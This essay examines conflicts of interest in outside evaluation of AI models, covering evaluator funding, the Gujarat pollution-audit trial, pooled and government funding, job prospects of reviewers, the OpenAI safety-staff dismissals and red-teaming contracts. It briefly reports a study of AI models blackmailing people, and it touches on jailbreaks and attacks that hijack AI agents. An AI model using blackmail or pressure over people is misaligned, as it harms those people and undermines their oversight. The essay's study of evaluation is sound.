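An evaluator can fund itself through donations instead of fees, as METR does. It takes no money from developers and refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its supporters include The Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the British government's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. Developers do give METR a significant number of free tokens, the units of text by which they normally bill for use of their models. They can withdraw these tokens, just as they can withdraw academics' credits.

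When a charity funds the evaluation, the developer can't punish a critical report by cutting the evaluator's pay. But Koivula and Tlaie describe philanthropic support for AI assessment as unpredictable and too small to sustain a large field. A charity can lose interest in the subject or run short of money just when developers are releasing more models to test.

Other evaluators accept donations from developers' staff. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that the nonprofit received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees. These were unrestricted donations from the employees' personal holdings, and Transluce received nothing from the companies. The policy allows paid evaluations, but Transluce had carried out none by November 2026.

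Staff donations are a weaker tie than a company contract in one respect, because employees give as individuals and some may want tougher scrutiny of their employer than its management does. But if Anthropic employees stopped giving, Transluce would lose about a third of its income. The percentage doesn't show whether the money came from one donor or fifty, which greatly affects how easily it could disappear. It also counts only people who worked for a developer when they gave, so it would exclude someone who had left a month earlier with a fortune in company shares.

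Owning shares in a developer can also give reviewers a conflict of interest. Koivula and Tlaie point out that assessors who used to work for an AI company may still own its shares, because employees often can't sell them for a set period. A damaging report could then lose its writer money, even with no contract or threat involved. Transluce bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems, and counts the holdings of spouses and dependents. Transluce itself owns no shares in developers.

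Transluce's policy also requires a report to disclose funding from the developer's immediate competitors and their staff. This is sensible, since an evaluator with many donors at Anthropic could have a reason to be hard on OpenAI as well as gentle with Anthropic. Transluce designed the policy to fit AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations. AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations.

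### Donors and people in common

Bak-Coleman thinks such policies miss the larger problem. In November 2026 he charted how billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. He wrote that much of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct giving to where it does the most good and has long funded work on risks from AI. Besides donors, he named Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, who had been a founding adviser to Transluce. He also named Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight and had worked for OpenAI and the charity Longview Philanthropy.

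Bak-Coleman expected critics to reply that some billionaires had moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and some former employees had sold their shares. He thinks the links would still give a reasonable outsider cause for doubt, a test he took from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy.

The evaluators' published rules address part of this criticism. METR bans donations from developers' staff, which removes the most direct route for a developer's wealth to reach it, and Transluce discloses how much it receives that way. Neither rule fully covers money that passes through a charity. For example, METR lists pooled funds run by Longview among its supporters, but the list doesn't show who paid into them.

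Still, a developer is less likely to retaliate against a charity-funded evaluator over a single finding, because it would have to persuade a wealthy investor to care about one report, and the investor would have to persuade the charity. This separation does less to prevent a shared outlook, because a charity may fund only people who already agree with it about which risks matter. Someone commissioning a review can ask an evaluator where its large donations originally came from and choose a second evaluator with different backers.

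### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best test of a different arrangement comes from audits of factory pollution in Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit to its pollution regulator. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution in its wastewater and chimney gases.

The system had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate from the regulator every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could void dishonest auditors' reports and revoke their certificates. Yet plants and auditors told researchers that a report sold for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), well below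 the cost of taking the measurements.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test replacement rules. They randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new rules for two years. The other plants stayed under the old rules.

Under the new rules, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. That was nearly twice the average of 24,000 that other plants reported paying, but it left only a small margin over the cost of the work. Engineering colleges then did independent back-checks. They repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks, without telling the auditor which ones.

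In the first year the auditors knew about the back-checks, but there was no stated penalty for failing one. In the second year the researchers tied pay to accuracy while keeping average pay the same. They ranked auditors by how far their readings differed from the back-checks and paid the most accurate half 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also ran unannounced back-checks at plants under the old rules. For particles in chimney gases, auditors reported only 7% of plants above the legal limit, while the back-checks found 59% above it. Auditors reported 73% of plants just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but the back-checks found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

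The new rules cut false readings of this kind by about 80%, leaving roughly 5 in every 100. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. But auditors under the new rules still placed 39% of plants just below the limit for particles, while the back-checks found 14% there.

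Plants under the new rules responded by polluting less. About six months after the final audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. The reduction was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the gap. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the gap shrank to 0.11, though they had evidence that those readings were genuine.

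The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the cuts came from the worst polluters. Those plants probably had the most reason to cut, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where a plant was only slightly over. Honest reports changed what plants did when a serious penalty was likely. The Belfer Center found few documented company responses to serious findings about AI models, so more candid evaluations might change AI companies' behavior less unless someone acts on them.

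### Why the experiment can't identify the part that worked

Every plant in the treatment group got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment, central payment, the higher fee or the back-checks each contributed. There were too few plants to test each part separately. Duflo and colleagues also expected some parts to fail on their own. Back-checks would do little if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. Random assignment would do little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking samples. With a higher fee but no checks, a plant could still pay its auditor on the side.

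Some results hint at what each part of the treatment did. Reported pollution at the treated plants fell during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, with no such jump at the other plants. This suggests that the accuracy pay had its own effect, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old rules after a recent back-check there, presumably because they realized that someone might check those reports too. Extra income by itself probably wasn't the cause, because firms that worked under both systems had that income in both and still reported differently.

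Gujarat adopted much of the package. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, plants still pay for their audits, at a fixed cost, but no longer choose their auditors. Software has assigned auditors at random across the state since March 2015. The new guidelines also require someone to double-check the auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. The 80% figure comes from the trial, not the statewide scheme.

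AI evaluation differs in ways that could reduce the effect. A second laboratory can check a reading by measuring the same chimney a few days later, but two honest red teams may find different weaknesses in the same model. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms that could do the same job. Assigning evaluators at random would make little difference if only two organizations can test a model's ability to help with biological weapons. Auditors spent about a day at a plant per visit, whereas an embedded evaluator may need months to learn a developer's systems, so frequent reassignment would waste much of that knowledge.

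### What a back-check has to cost the reviewer

An example, again with invented figures, shows why the parts of the Gujarat package depend on each other. A developer pays an evaluator $300,000 a year and will soon decide whether to renew the contract for three more years, worth $900,000. If the chance of renewal is again 90% after a favorable report and 60% after a critical one, a critical report costs the evaluator (0.90 − 0.60) × $900,000, or $270,000, in expected income.

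Now add a 20% chance that someone back-checks the finding, and assume that a back-check always exposes a softened report. The evaluator loses money by softening only if the expected penalty is greater than the expected gain:

0.20 × penalty > $270,000, so the penalty must exceed $1.35 million

That is four and a half years of fees, and few small evaluators could pay it. Even a penalty equal to the full $900,000 would be too small, because a 20% chance of losing it is an expected loss of only $180,000. With that penalty, the chance of a back-check would have to be above 30%. If back-checks exposed only half of the softened reports they examined, the penalty would have to exceed $2.7 million at a 20% back-check rate.

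If an outside body chooses the next evaluator at random, a critical report doesn't reduce an evaluator's chance of getting the work, so the $270,000 loss falls to zero. A modest penalty can then be enough to encourage candor. In Gujarat, the best and worst auditors' pay differed by only 17,500 rupees per audit, far less than an auditor could lose by upsetting a regular client.

Like the earlier formula, this calculation measures only financial pressure, and it treats each finding separately. If a reviewer softens ten findings and each has a 20% chance of being back-checked, there is an 89% chance that at least one will be. Back-checks are therefore better at catching a reviewer who is habitually lenient than one who softens a single sentence about the most important risk.

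### Pooled funds

A pooled fund collects money from several developers or through a levy and uses it to pay reviewers, so that no developer pays its own. Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier developers contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the reviewers and pay them. At mid-2025 spending levels, a large company would have contributed about $10 million to $50 million, similar to what big American companies pay their financial auditors.

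That may be too little for embedded work. Anthropic's planned $1 billion over five years averages $200 million a year, though some of that will go to building capacity rather than to reviews. The percentage would be easy to raise. Making companies pay is harder, since a developer that joins voluntarily can leave after a report it dislikes.

Kalkar and colleagues therefore want the law to compel payment. They cite the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American public companies and can take legal action against companies that don't pay its fees. They contrast it with the Oversight Board that hears appeals about Meta's content decisions. Meta can't take back the initial $130 million it put into an irrevocable trust for that board, but the board still relies on Meta to add money to the trust.

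Their design would also have one body decide which evaluators qualify and a separate fund administrator, with its own governance, assign and pay them. Neither developers nor evaluators would help run the fund. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeat tests and incident investigations, which neither the companies that paid in nor the original evaluator could veto.

A pool has its own risk, because evaluators would have to please whoever runs it. An evaluator that fell out with one developer could still work for another, but if it fell out with a single national fund, it might have no other source of work. Assigning work at random among qualified evaluators would limit the administrator's power over them, as would publishing the reasons for removing any evaluator from the list.

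### Government money

Governments can pay for reviews from taxes or from fees they charge developers. In the United States, drug companies have paid fees since 1992 toward the Food and Drug Administration's review of their trials, and the agency makes the decision. As with a pooled fund, a company can't stop paying its reviewer because it dislikes the result.

A government can also compel access, which a charity can't. But Kalkar and colleagues warn about political shifts, funding restrictions and limits on public salaries, which would make it much harder to compete with AI companies for staff. A ministry promoting the national AI industry may also dislike a report that embarrasses a leading company. Multi-year budgets and a duty to publish would make political pressure harder to apply.

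An evaluator can combine public money with other funding. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, receives joint funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle manufacturers. Committees independent of both funders evaluate its projects. An AI evaluator with a similar mix of funders could lose one and keep working.

### Licensed private verifiers

Several American laws and bills rely on independent verification organizations, private bodies that a government licenses to check AI systems against set standards. Connecticut began a pilot in 2026 that can approve up to five. A federal bill, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require large developers to have a licensed verifier assess them every six months. Sources disagree on whether California passed its verifier bill, SB 813. Kalkar and colleagues report that the state did so in September 2026, while the Institute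 for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the bill as having failed.

Supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than legislators do and can update technical standards faster. They expect competition to keep the quality of verification high. The Institute for Law and AI objects that developers would typically select and pay their own verifiers under these plans, so verifiers could compete by being lenient. Evidence from Gujarat supports this objection. Auditors there had licenses, qualifications and a three-year limit with each client, but still filed many false readings.

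A license can keep out unqualified firms, and the threat of losing it matters if someone regularly checks the work. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favorable auditor. They also recommend urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Lawmakers could go further at little cost by letting the licensing body assign verifiers to developers, much as Gujarat uses software to assign auditors.

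### Insurers who carry the risk

The Institute for Law and AI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. Unlike an ordinary auditor, an insurer that underestimates a danger loses money when the claims arrive, so it has a reason to want an accurate review. It can hire its own evaluators and charge careless developers higher premiums. Insurers still have some reason to be lenient, because they compete for customers.

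Relying on insurers works best for harms that are frequent enough to price and small enough to pay for. Koivula and Tlaie caution that AI risks may be global, unlike those of the car industry, and that insurance would need strong liability laws behind it. An insurer whose policy pays out at most $1 billion loses the same amount in a $1 billion accident as in a $100 billion one, so it has no financial reason to care about the difference, even though the larger accident worries AI evaluators most. It also has little reason to look for harms that no court would make the developer pay for. Some insurers may not want the business at all. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' requests about excluding AI risks from their policies.

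### Commissioning a review before a fund exists

A developer that needs a review now can still give up the choice of reviewer. It can deposit a fixed fee with a university or other outside body, agree on a list of qualified evaluators, and let that body pick one at random. The developer must not be able to remove an evaluator from the list because of an earlier report. Part of the deposit can pay for a second evaluator to repeat some of the tests.

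If only one organization has the necessary skills, a lottery is impossible. The developer can instead commit to several years of payment before work begins. In the example above, a guaranteed three-year contract would remove the $270,000 loss during those years, but the pressure would return as renewal approached.

Reviewers can compare the proposed fee with the cost of doing the tests properly. In Gujarat, the going rate for an audit was less than a proper audit cost, which suggested even before the back-checks that some auditors weren't taking the readings they reported.

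## Handling job prospects: interns, fellows and junior researchers

If an outside body pays reviewers a fixed fee, a developer can't use their pay to influence a report. But reviewers who hope to work for the developer still have a reason to please it, and interns and fellows often apply for placements partly because they want such a job.

### Why a job can matter more than the fee

Anthropic's advertised stipend of $3,850 a week comes to about $65,000 over a 17-week fellowship. In an invented example, a permanent job at the developer pays $150,000 a year more than a fellow's next-best option and lasts three years, so it is worth an extra $450,000 to the fellow. If a critical paper reduced the chance of an offer by a fairly small amount, from 35% to 25%, the expected loss would be 0.10 × $450,000, or $45,000, which is more than two-thirds of the stipend.

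A fellow who doesn't want to work for the developer may still need help from its staff. Other employers and universities will ask for a reference, and the mentor, who works for the developer, is the natural person to write it. A paper also attracts more attention with a well-known researcher's name on it, and a mentor who dislikes the findings can decline to be an author.

Immigration rules can make losing a job much worse. In the United States, someone on an H-1B work visa generally has up to 60 days after a job ends to find another sponsor, change status or leave. An evaluator on this visa at a small organization may therefore worry that they will have to leave the country if their report loses the organization its main contract.

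The field also has few employers, and their staff know each other. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's acknowledgment that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works in a shared research center that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for accountants. Junior researchers may worry that one developer's opinion of them can reach the next employer informally.

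### What fellowships offer and leave open

Anthropic wants its fellows to produce something public, such as a paper, on questions that fit the company's research priorities. More than 65% of past fellows have published work from their fellowship. In an earlier cohort, over 80% produced papers, according to the University of Chicago's student listing, *Anthropic Fellows Program*. Projects can fail and recent fellows may still be writing, so these figures don't show that Anthropic blocked the rest.

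The company's description of the program doesn't cover who approves a paper before publication. Applicants should ask about this before they accept, and ask whether they could publish without their mentor if the two disagreed about the results. These questions matter just as much at OpenAI, where fellows must deliver something by the end of the program and so have little time to argue about wording.

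Some unwelcome results do get published. Anthropic uses the fellows' study of blackmail by AI models to advertise the program, so alarming findings aren't necessarily bad for a fellow's career there. But that study found harmful behavior in models from several developers, and a paper about a weakness found only in Anthropic's models would be a harder test of whether unwelcome findings hurt a fellow's prospects.

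Anthropic has hired more than 35% of fellows, but this figure is hard to interpret because it doesn't show whether fellows whose work embarrassed the company were hired as often as equally skilled fellows whose work didn't. A developer could let an outside researcher compare the two groups, though with about 200 fellows only a large gap would be detectable. Anthropic says it has helped many other fellows into full-time safety work elsewhere, which gives fellows some alternatives.

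### Reviewers who joined the companies they had judged

People who rate companies often go on to work for them, and researchers have checked their earlier ratings for favoritism. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied credit analysts who left rating agencies to join companies they had rated. It compared each analyst's rating of the future employer with another agency's rating of the same company. As the move approached, the departing analysts became more generous relative to the other agency. If the company had become safer, both agencies should have raised its rating. The study found no sign that these analysts inflated ratings for the other companies they covered.

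Stock analysts, who advise investors on which shares to buy, seem to favor companies they may go on to work for. Lourie (2019), in *The Revolving Door of Sell-Side Analysts*, found that analysts who went to work for a company they covered had been more optimistic about it in their last year as analysts. Some of that optimism may have been sincere, since people prefer to join companies they expect to do well, but it still gave investors who relied on the forecasts a rosier picture.

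Patent examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent, and many later join the law firms that file applications. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that US examiners granted over a tenth more patents to the firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms where the examiners might have found work. It was strongest in years when firms were hiring, and the resulting patents were of lower quality, as measured by citations from later patents. A rule that applies only once someone has an offer would miss most of this leniency, because an examiner can favor several possible employers and later join only one of them or none.

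The prospect of a job at an investment bank could also give credit rating analysts a reason to be accurate. In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2020) traced the later careers of Moody's analysts who rated mortgage-backed and similar securities between 2000 and 2009. Those whose ratings held up better were more likely to get jobs at the investment banks that put such securities together and sold them.

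Government lawyers may respond to job prospects in the same way. DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, traced the careers of 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission across 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Overall, the evidence fit the idea that lawyers enforced the law more aggressively to show future employers their skill. But in some groups of lawyers, it fit the idea that they went easy on potential employers.

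These results conflict less than they appear to, because Kempf measured how good analysts were at their work in general, while Cornaggia and colleagues looked for favors to one particular company. An analyst could be careful with most ratings and still be generous with one that might lead to a job. What the employer can see also matters. A bad rating becomes obvious when the security fails, so a bank can tell which analysts are good. A wrongly granted patent may never be challenged, but the law firm that wanted it knows immediately that it was granted.

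A fellow who publishes a benchmark with its code is more like Kempf's analysts, because other researchers can rerun the test and several employers can judge the work. An evaluator who writes a confidential assessment of an unreleased model has more in common with the patent examiner, since the developer reads every sentence and hardly anyone else can check it. Job prospects are therefore likely to do more harm in pre-release reviews than in most fellowship research, though no one appears to have tested this with AI reviewers.

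### The METR evaluator in job talks with Anthropic

The best-known AI case is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people and held around fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff.

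METR's report disclosed that one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and Bak-Coleman (2026) drew attention to this in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. On the AEF-1 checklist, METR had correctly answered "No" to the question about staff who work for the developer at the same time, since that question doesn't cover job talks. The public therefore learned about the talks because METR disclosed more than the checklist required.

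Bak-Coleman describes no response other than disclosure. He includes the evaluator among those who worked on the assessment, and does not mention a recusal or say when the talks began. To judge how much the conflict mattered, a reader would need to know which interviews and analyses the evaluator handled after the talks began, and whether a colleague repeated them.

METR's conflict-of-interest policy calls for much of this information. As Bak-Coleman quotes it, the policy requires METR to record any potential conflicts in full and how the staff concerned contributed, then to consider whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment less. This is a good test, but METR applies it to its own staff. Someone outside METR could apply it more credibly, especially when losing an evaluator would delay the report.

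It isn't obvious which finding a biased evaluator would have favored. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on clearly specified tasks. That is worrying for safety, but it might also appeal to investors, and Bak-Coleman describes the work as an assessment before Anthropic's stock market listing. METR did challenge how Anthropic had publicly described its research speedup. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic had said it was "not yet" a factor of two, while METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. This is some evidence of candor, though it can't rule out subtler bias in METR's other judgments.

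The conflict also matters more here because readers could not check the report and had to rely on the evaluators' judgment. METR estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the recent acceleration, a figure Brinsa describes as subjective, and Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence behind the main conclusions. The team was small enough that one person could have had a real influence on its judgment.

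Three weeks before the report appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defined independent evaluators as those who don't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A reviewer discussing a job with the company may not own shares yet, but jobs at AI companies commonly come with them. A stricter definition would treat shares under negotiation as if the reviewer already owned them.

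### The OpenAI dismissals

Reviewers who work inside a developer get much of their information from its staff, who also have jobs to protect. Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

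OpenAI said the three researchers it dismissed had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and didn't link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. In a later statement, reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust.

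The researchers described events differently. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said she had been given that access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. He worked with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored and, according to the researchers' joint letter, removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

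The letter, published on October 8, also denied that the three had leaked concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model to a news site. It warned that the company might use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or giving outside auditors less access. But OpenAI announced embedded assessors the following month, so it didn't give up on outside review altogether.

OpenAI has never published the specific violations, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company that shares secrets with outsiders needs to be able to dismiss people who handle them carelessly. But employees can't know how to avoid the same violations if the company doesn't explain what the three did wrong. Wang said the message to remaining staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next. Even if she is mistaken about OpenAI's motives, staff who believe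 her will be more guarded with the next evaluator.

A junior employee or fellow assigned to help an outside reviewer should ask for written instructions on what they may share and who decides doubtful cases. Keeping a log of what they hand over is also worthwhile. It protects the developer if someone leaks information, and the employee if a manager later objects to an exchange that the instructions allowed. An evaluation organization can make both the instructions and the log a condition of starting work.

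### Reporting job talks and stepping aside

A duty to report job talks needs a definition of when they begin, because people can persuade themselves that coffee with a recruiter doesn't count. US government ethics rules generally treat an official as seeking employment once the official has sent a company a résumé or responded to an approach with anything other than a refusal. From then on, the official must stay out of matters that affect that company. Senior officials must also report job negotiations in writing within three business days.

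An evaluation organization could copy these rules almost word for word. It could also ask the developer to promise that its recruiters won't approach anyone on the review team until the report is published, or will at least tell the organization first. This takes some of the burden off junior evaluators, who may find it awkward to tell their manager that they are thinking of leaving. The manager has to treat these disclosures as routine, because evaluators will soon stop disclosing job talks if the organization punishes them for it.

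Reporting a job prospect achieves little unless someone else then takes over the evaluator's work. The evaluator should stop interviewing the developer's staff, scoring results and drafting conclusions. Losing someone partway through a review is hard on a small team. METR's assessment lasted eleven weeks, and a replacement would have needed time to learn what the original evaluator knew. Recusal becomes a realistic option if the team plans for a reserve evaluator from the start and obtains the necessary security approval for them.

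An evaluator can hope for a job long before the first conversation about it, so someone should also recheck the evaluator's earlier work. American law requires credit rating agencies to do this when an analyst leaves to work for a company that he or she helped rate. The agency must review whether a conflict of interest influenced those ratings over the previous year, and correct them if it did. An organization that evaluates AI systems could have a colleague rescore a sample of the departing evaluator's transcripts without seeing the original scores. If the new scores are consistently harsher, the organization should publish a correction.

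Reporting an interest in working for the developer is uninformative for fellows already inside it, since so many of them may want a job there. It makes more sense to separate the hiring decision from the findings. The developer could commit in advance to judging fellows on their methods, code and reasoning, and have people outside the mentor's team make the decision. It could also make some offers before the results are known. An offer that doesn't depend on the paper removes most of the financial pressure, though the fellow will still want to get along with future colleagues.

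### Cooling-off periods in a small field

A cooling-off period stops a reviewer from joining the developer for a fixed time after the review. It makes a job less attractive as a reward for a mild report, because the reviewer has to wait and the developer may have filled the position by then. US bank supervision has a narrow version that applies only to senior examiners. Someone who was a bank's senior examiner for at least two months of their final year in government can't take a paid position with that bank for a year after leaving.

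In auditing, the restriction falls on the firm instead. A US accounting firm generally can't audit a company if the company's chief executive or a senior finance officer worked on its audit for that firm within the past year. The auditor can take the job, but the firm then loses the client, which gives the firm a strong reason to watch for such moves. A small AI evaluator under the same rule might not survive losing a client.

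*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends cooling-off periods for a different reason, to protect the developer's trade secrets. Protecting secrets requires keeping reviewers from working for the developer's competitors, while protecting candor requires keeping them from working for the developer they reviewed. If five developers could use a specialist's skills, the candor rule would bar the specialist from one and the secrecy rule from the other four, so a person subject to both would have no developer to work for until the period ended.

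Few people early in their careers would accept those terms without compensation. Paying someone on a $200,000 salary to wait six months costs $100,000, a third of the $300,000 annual fee in the earlier example. If the developer covers this cost, the contract should fix the amount before the review begins and require payment whatever the report concludes. Anyone planning a restriction also needs legal advice. California, where METR and several developers are based, generally voids contracts that stop employees from taking other jobs after they leave, and agreements between organizations not to hire each other's staff can raise antitrust problems.

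A reasonable compromise is to make people who lead a review or write its conclusions wait six months to a year before joining a company they evaluated, with no waiting period for those who only run tests under supervision. Fellows should also be exempt, because a ban would close one of the main routes into the field to prevent a bias that nobody has yet measured in their work. Better pay at evaluation organizations would also make leaving less tempting. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay, although Apollo benefits from that view.

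People also move from developers to evaluators. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and later contributed to a METR risk report that covered OpenAI. Bak-Coleman points out that the report's AEF-1 checklist omits Cunningham's recent employment at OpenAI. The journal *PNAS* asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months. Former employees know where to look for problems, so banning them from every review of their old company would waste that knowledge. They could instead declare the job for four years after leaving, and avoid judging systems or safeguards they helped build.

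### Supervisors, signatures and dissent

A fellow needs at least one senior supervisor who doesn't work for the developer. A university professor or a researcher at an evaluation organization could meet the fellow every two weeks, read the raw results and comment on drafts before the mentor edits them. This supervisor can also write a reference, so the fellow's next application doesn't depend entirely on the developer. The developer shouldn't fund the outside supervisor, who would then have the same conflict of interest as the mentor.

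Evaluation organizations can protect junior staff by signing reports as an institution. METR lists itself, not individual employees, as the author of its Anthropic assessment. A recruiter then can't tell who insisted on the harshest paragraph. The protection is weaker in embedded work, where the developer's staff have worked directly with the evaluators and know who asked the awkward questions. But junior researchers also need published work with their names on it. The organization can credit the whole team in alphabetical order without attaching names to particular findings.

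A joint signature shouldn't hide disagreement. According to Brinsa, METR reported that its team wasn't unanimous about the main estimate. A junior evaluator who disagrees should also be able to add a short unsigned dissent, which the senior author can answer but not remove.

Finally, a reviewer who thinks a supervisor is suppressing a finding needs someone else to go to. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends making a senior employee responsible for responding to findings, with serious or unresolved concerns going to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. A complaint about pressure on a reviewer should go straight to the oversight body. Korbak said OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, so complaining to that executive would have done little to help him. The three researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight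 groups, but only after they had lost their jobs.

On the first day, an intern or fellow should get the name of a contact at the oversight body and a written promise that using this contact won't affect their stipend, reference or chance of a job. The promise is easier to enforce if the developer has to give written reasons for ending a placement early and let someone outside the team review them. For a fellow on a four-month placement, that review has to take days, because a three-month review would finish after the fellowship had ended.

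## Writing contracts for hired red-teamers and test writers

Unlike a fellow, who works with the developer's staff for months, a hired red-teamer may spend only a few days on a model and never meet the people who read the report. The contract may be the tester's only protection if the developer dislikes a finding. Individual testers usually have to accept standard terms, so whoever commissions the work should write protections into the contract from the start.

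### Testing for repair and testing for the public

Confidentiality is often reasonable when testers look for faults so that the developer can fix them, at least until the fixes are made, because the details could help attackers. But if the testers' work appears in a system card as evidence that a model is safe, the public needs to know what they examined, for how long, under what restrictions and with what result.

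OpenAI similarly distinguishes outside assessment, which it describes as a way to confirm safety claims, from red-teaming, which it describes as a way to stress-test particular safeguards and supply data for new tests. But the same work can serve both purposes. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says that more than 100 outside red-teamers from 29 countries worked on GPT-4o before its launch. That may reassure a reader, but it doesn't show what the red-teamers found.

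A contract can make confidentiality depend on how the developer uses the work. A clause might say, "If the developer cites this testing in public, the tester may publish its scope, hours, restrictions and main findings, leaving out details that would help an attacker." The developer could still keep the testing private if it used the results only to fix the system, but it couldn't advertise the testing while keeping the results secret.

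### Scope and time

A narrow scope can keep a serious fault out of a red-teamer's report. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. One worked in a team of four that divided up a list of keywords and discussed nothing beyond it. Another checked whether a government chatbot would repeat any of four to five thousand sensitive terms. A system could pass both checks and still give people dangerous advice. A manager also told testers to skip methods already documented online, assuming engineers would have fixed those problems, so the testing could not show whether they had.

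Public bounty programs, which pay outsiders for reporting faults, have limits too. The safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March excludes jailbreaks (ways to get a model to ignore its restrictions), although the company runs private campaigns on some of them. A fault that lets an attacker hijack a user's AI agent qualifies only if it can be reproduced at least half the time. An attack that worked 10% of the time would not qualify, even though it would succeed about 100,000 times in a million attempts. According to *FLARE-AI* (2026), many AI bounties also exclude bias and misinformation.

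Thresholds like these stop staff from wasting time on flukes, so they make sense for deciding who gets a reward, but they shouldn't limit what a tester can report. The scope clause could say, "The tester may report any safety problem noticed during the work, and the developer will record it even if it is out of scope."

Too little time can suppress findings just as effectively. Eleven of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. By then, a serious finding threatens the launch date. The time allowed varies widely. OpenAI reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that the longest continuous pre-release access any outside evaluator had to its o3 model was more than two weeks. GPT-4o's red-teamers had several months with different versions.

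The contract should fix a minimum number of paid hours, the dates of access, the usage limits and the model version to test. Testers need paid time in reserve, perhaps 20% of the original hours, in case they find a promising lead on the last day. A developer that changes the model substantially after the test should pay for a retest or disclose that the testers saw an earlier version.

### Pay by the hour, the task or the finding

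Paying testers for their time, as OpenAI does in its Red Teaming Network, doesn't directly reward a favorable result, but it doesn't reward effort either. A tester who wants to be invited back can spend that time on tests the model is likely to pass.

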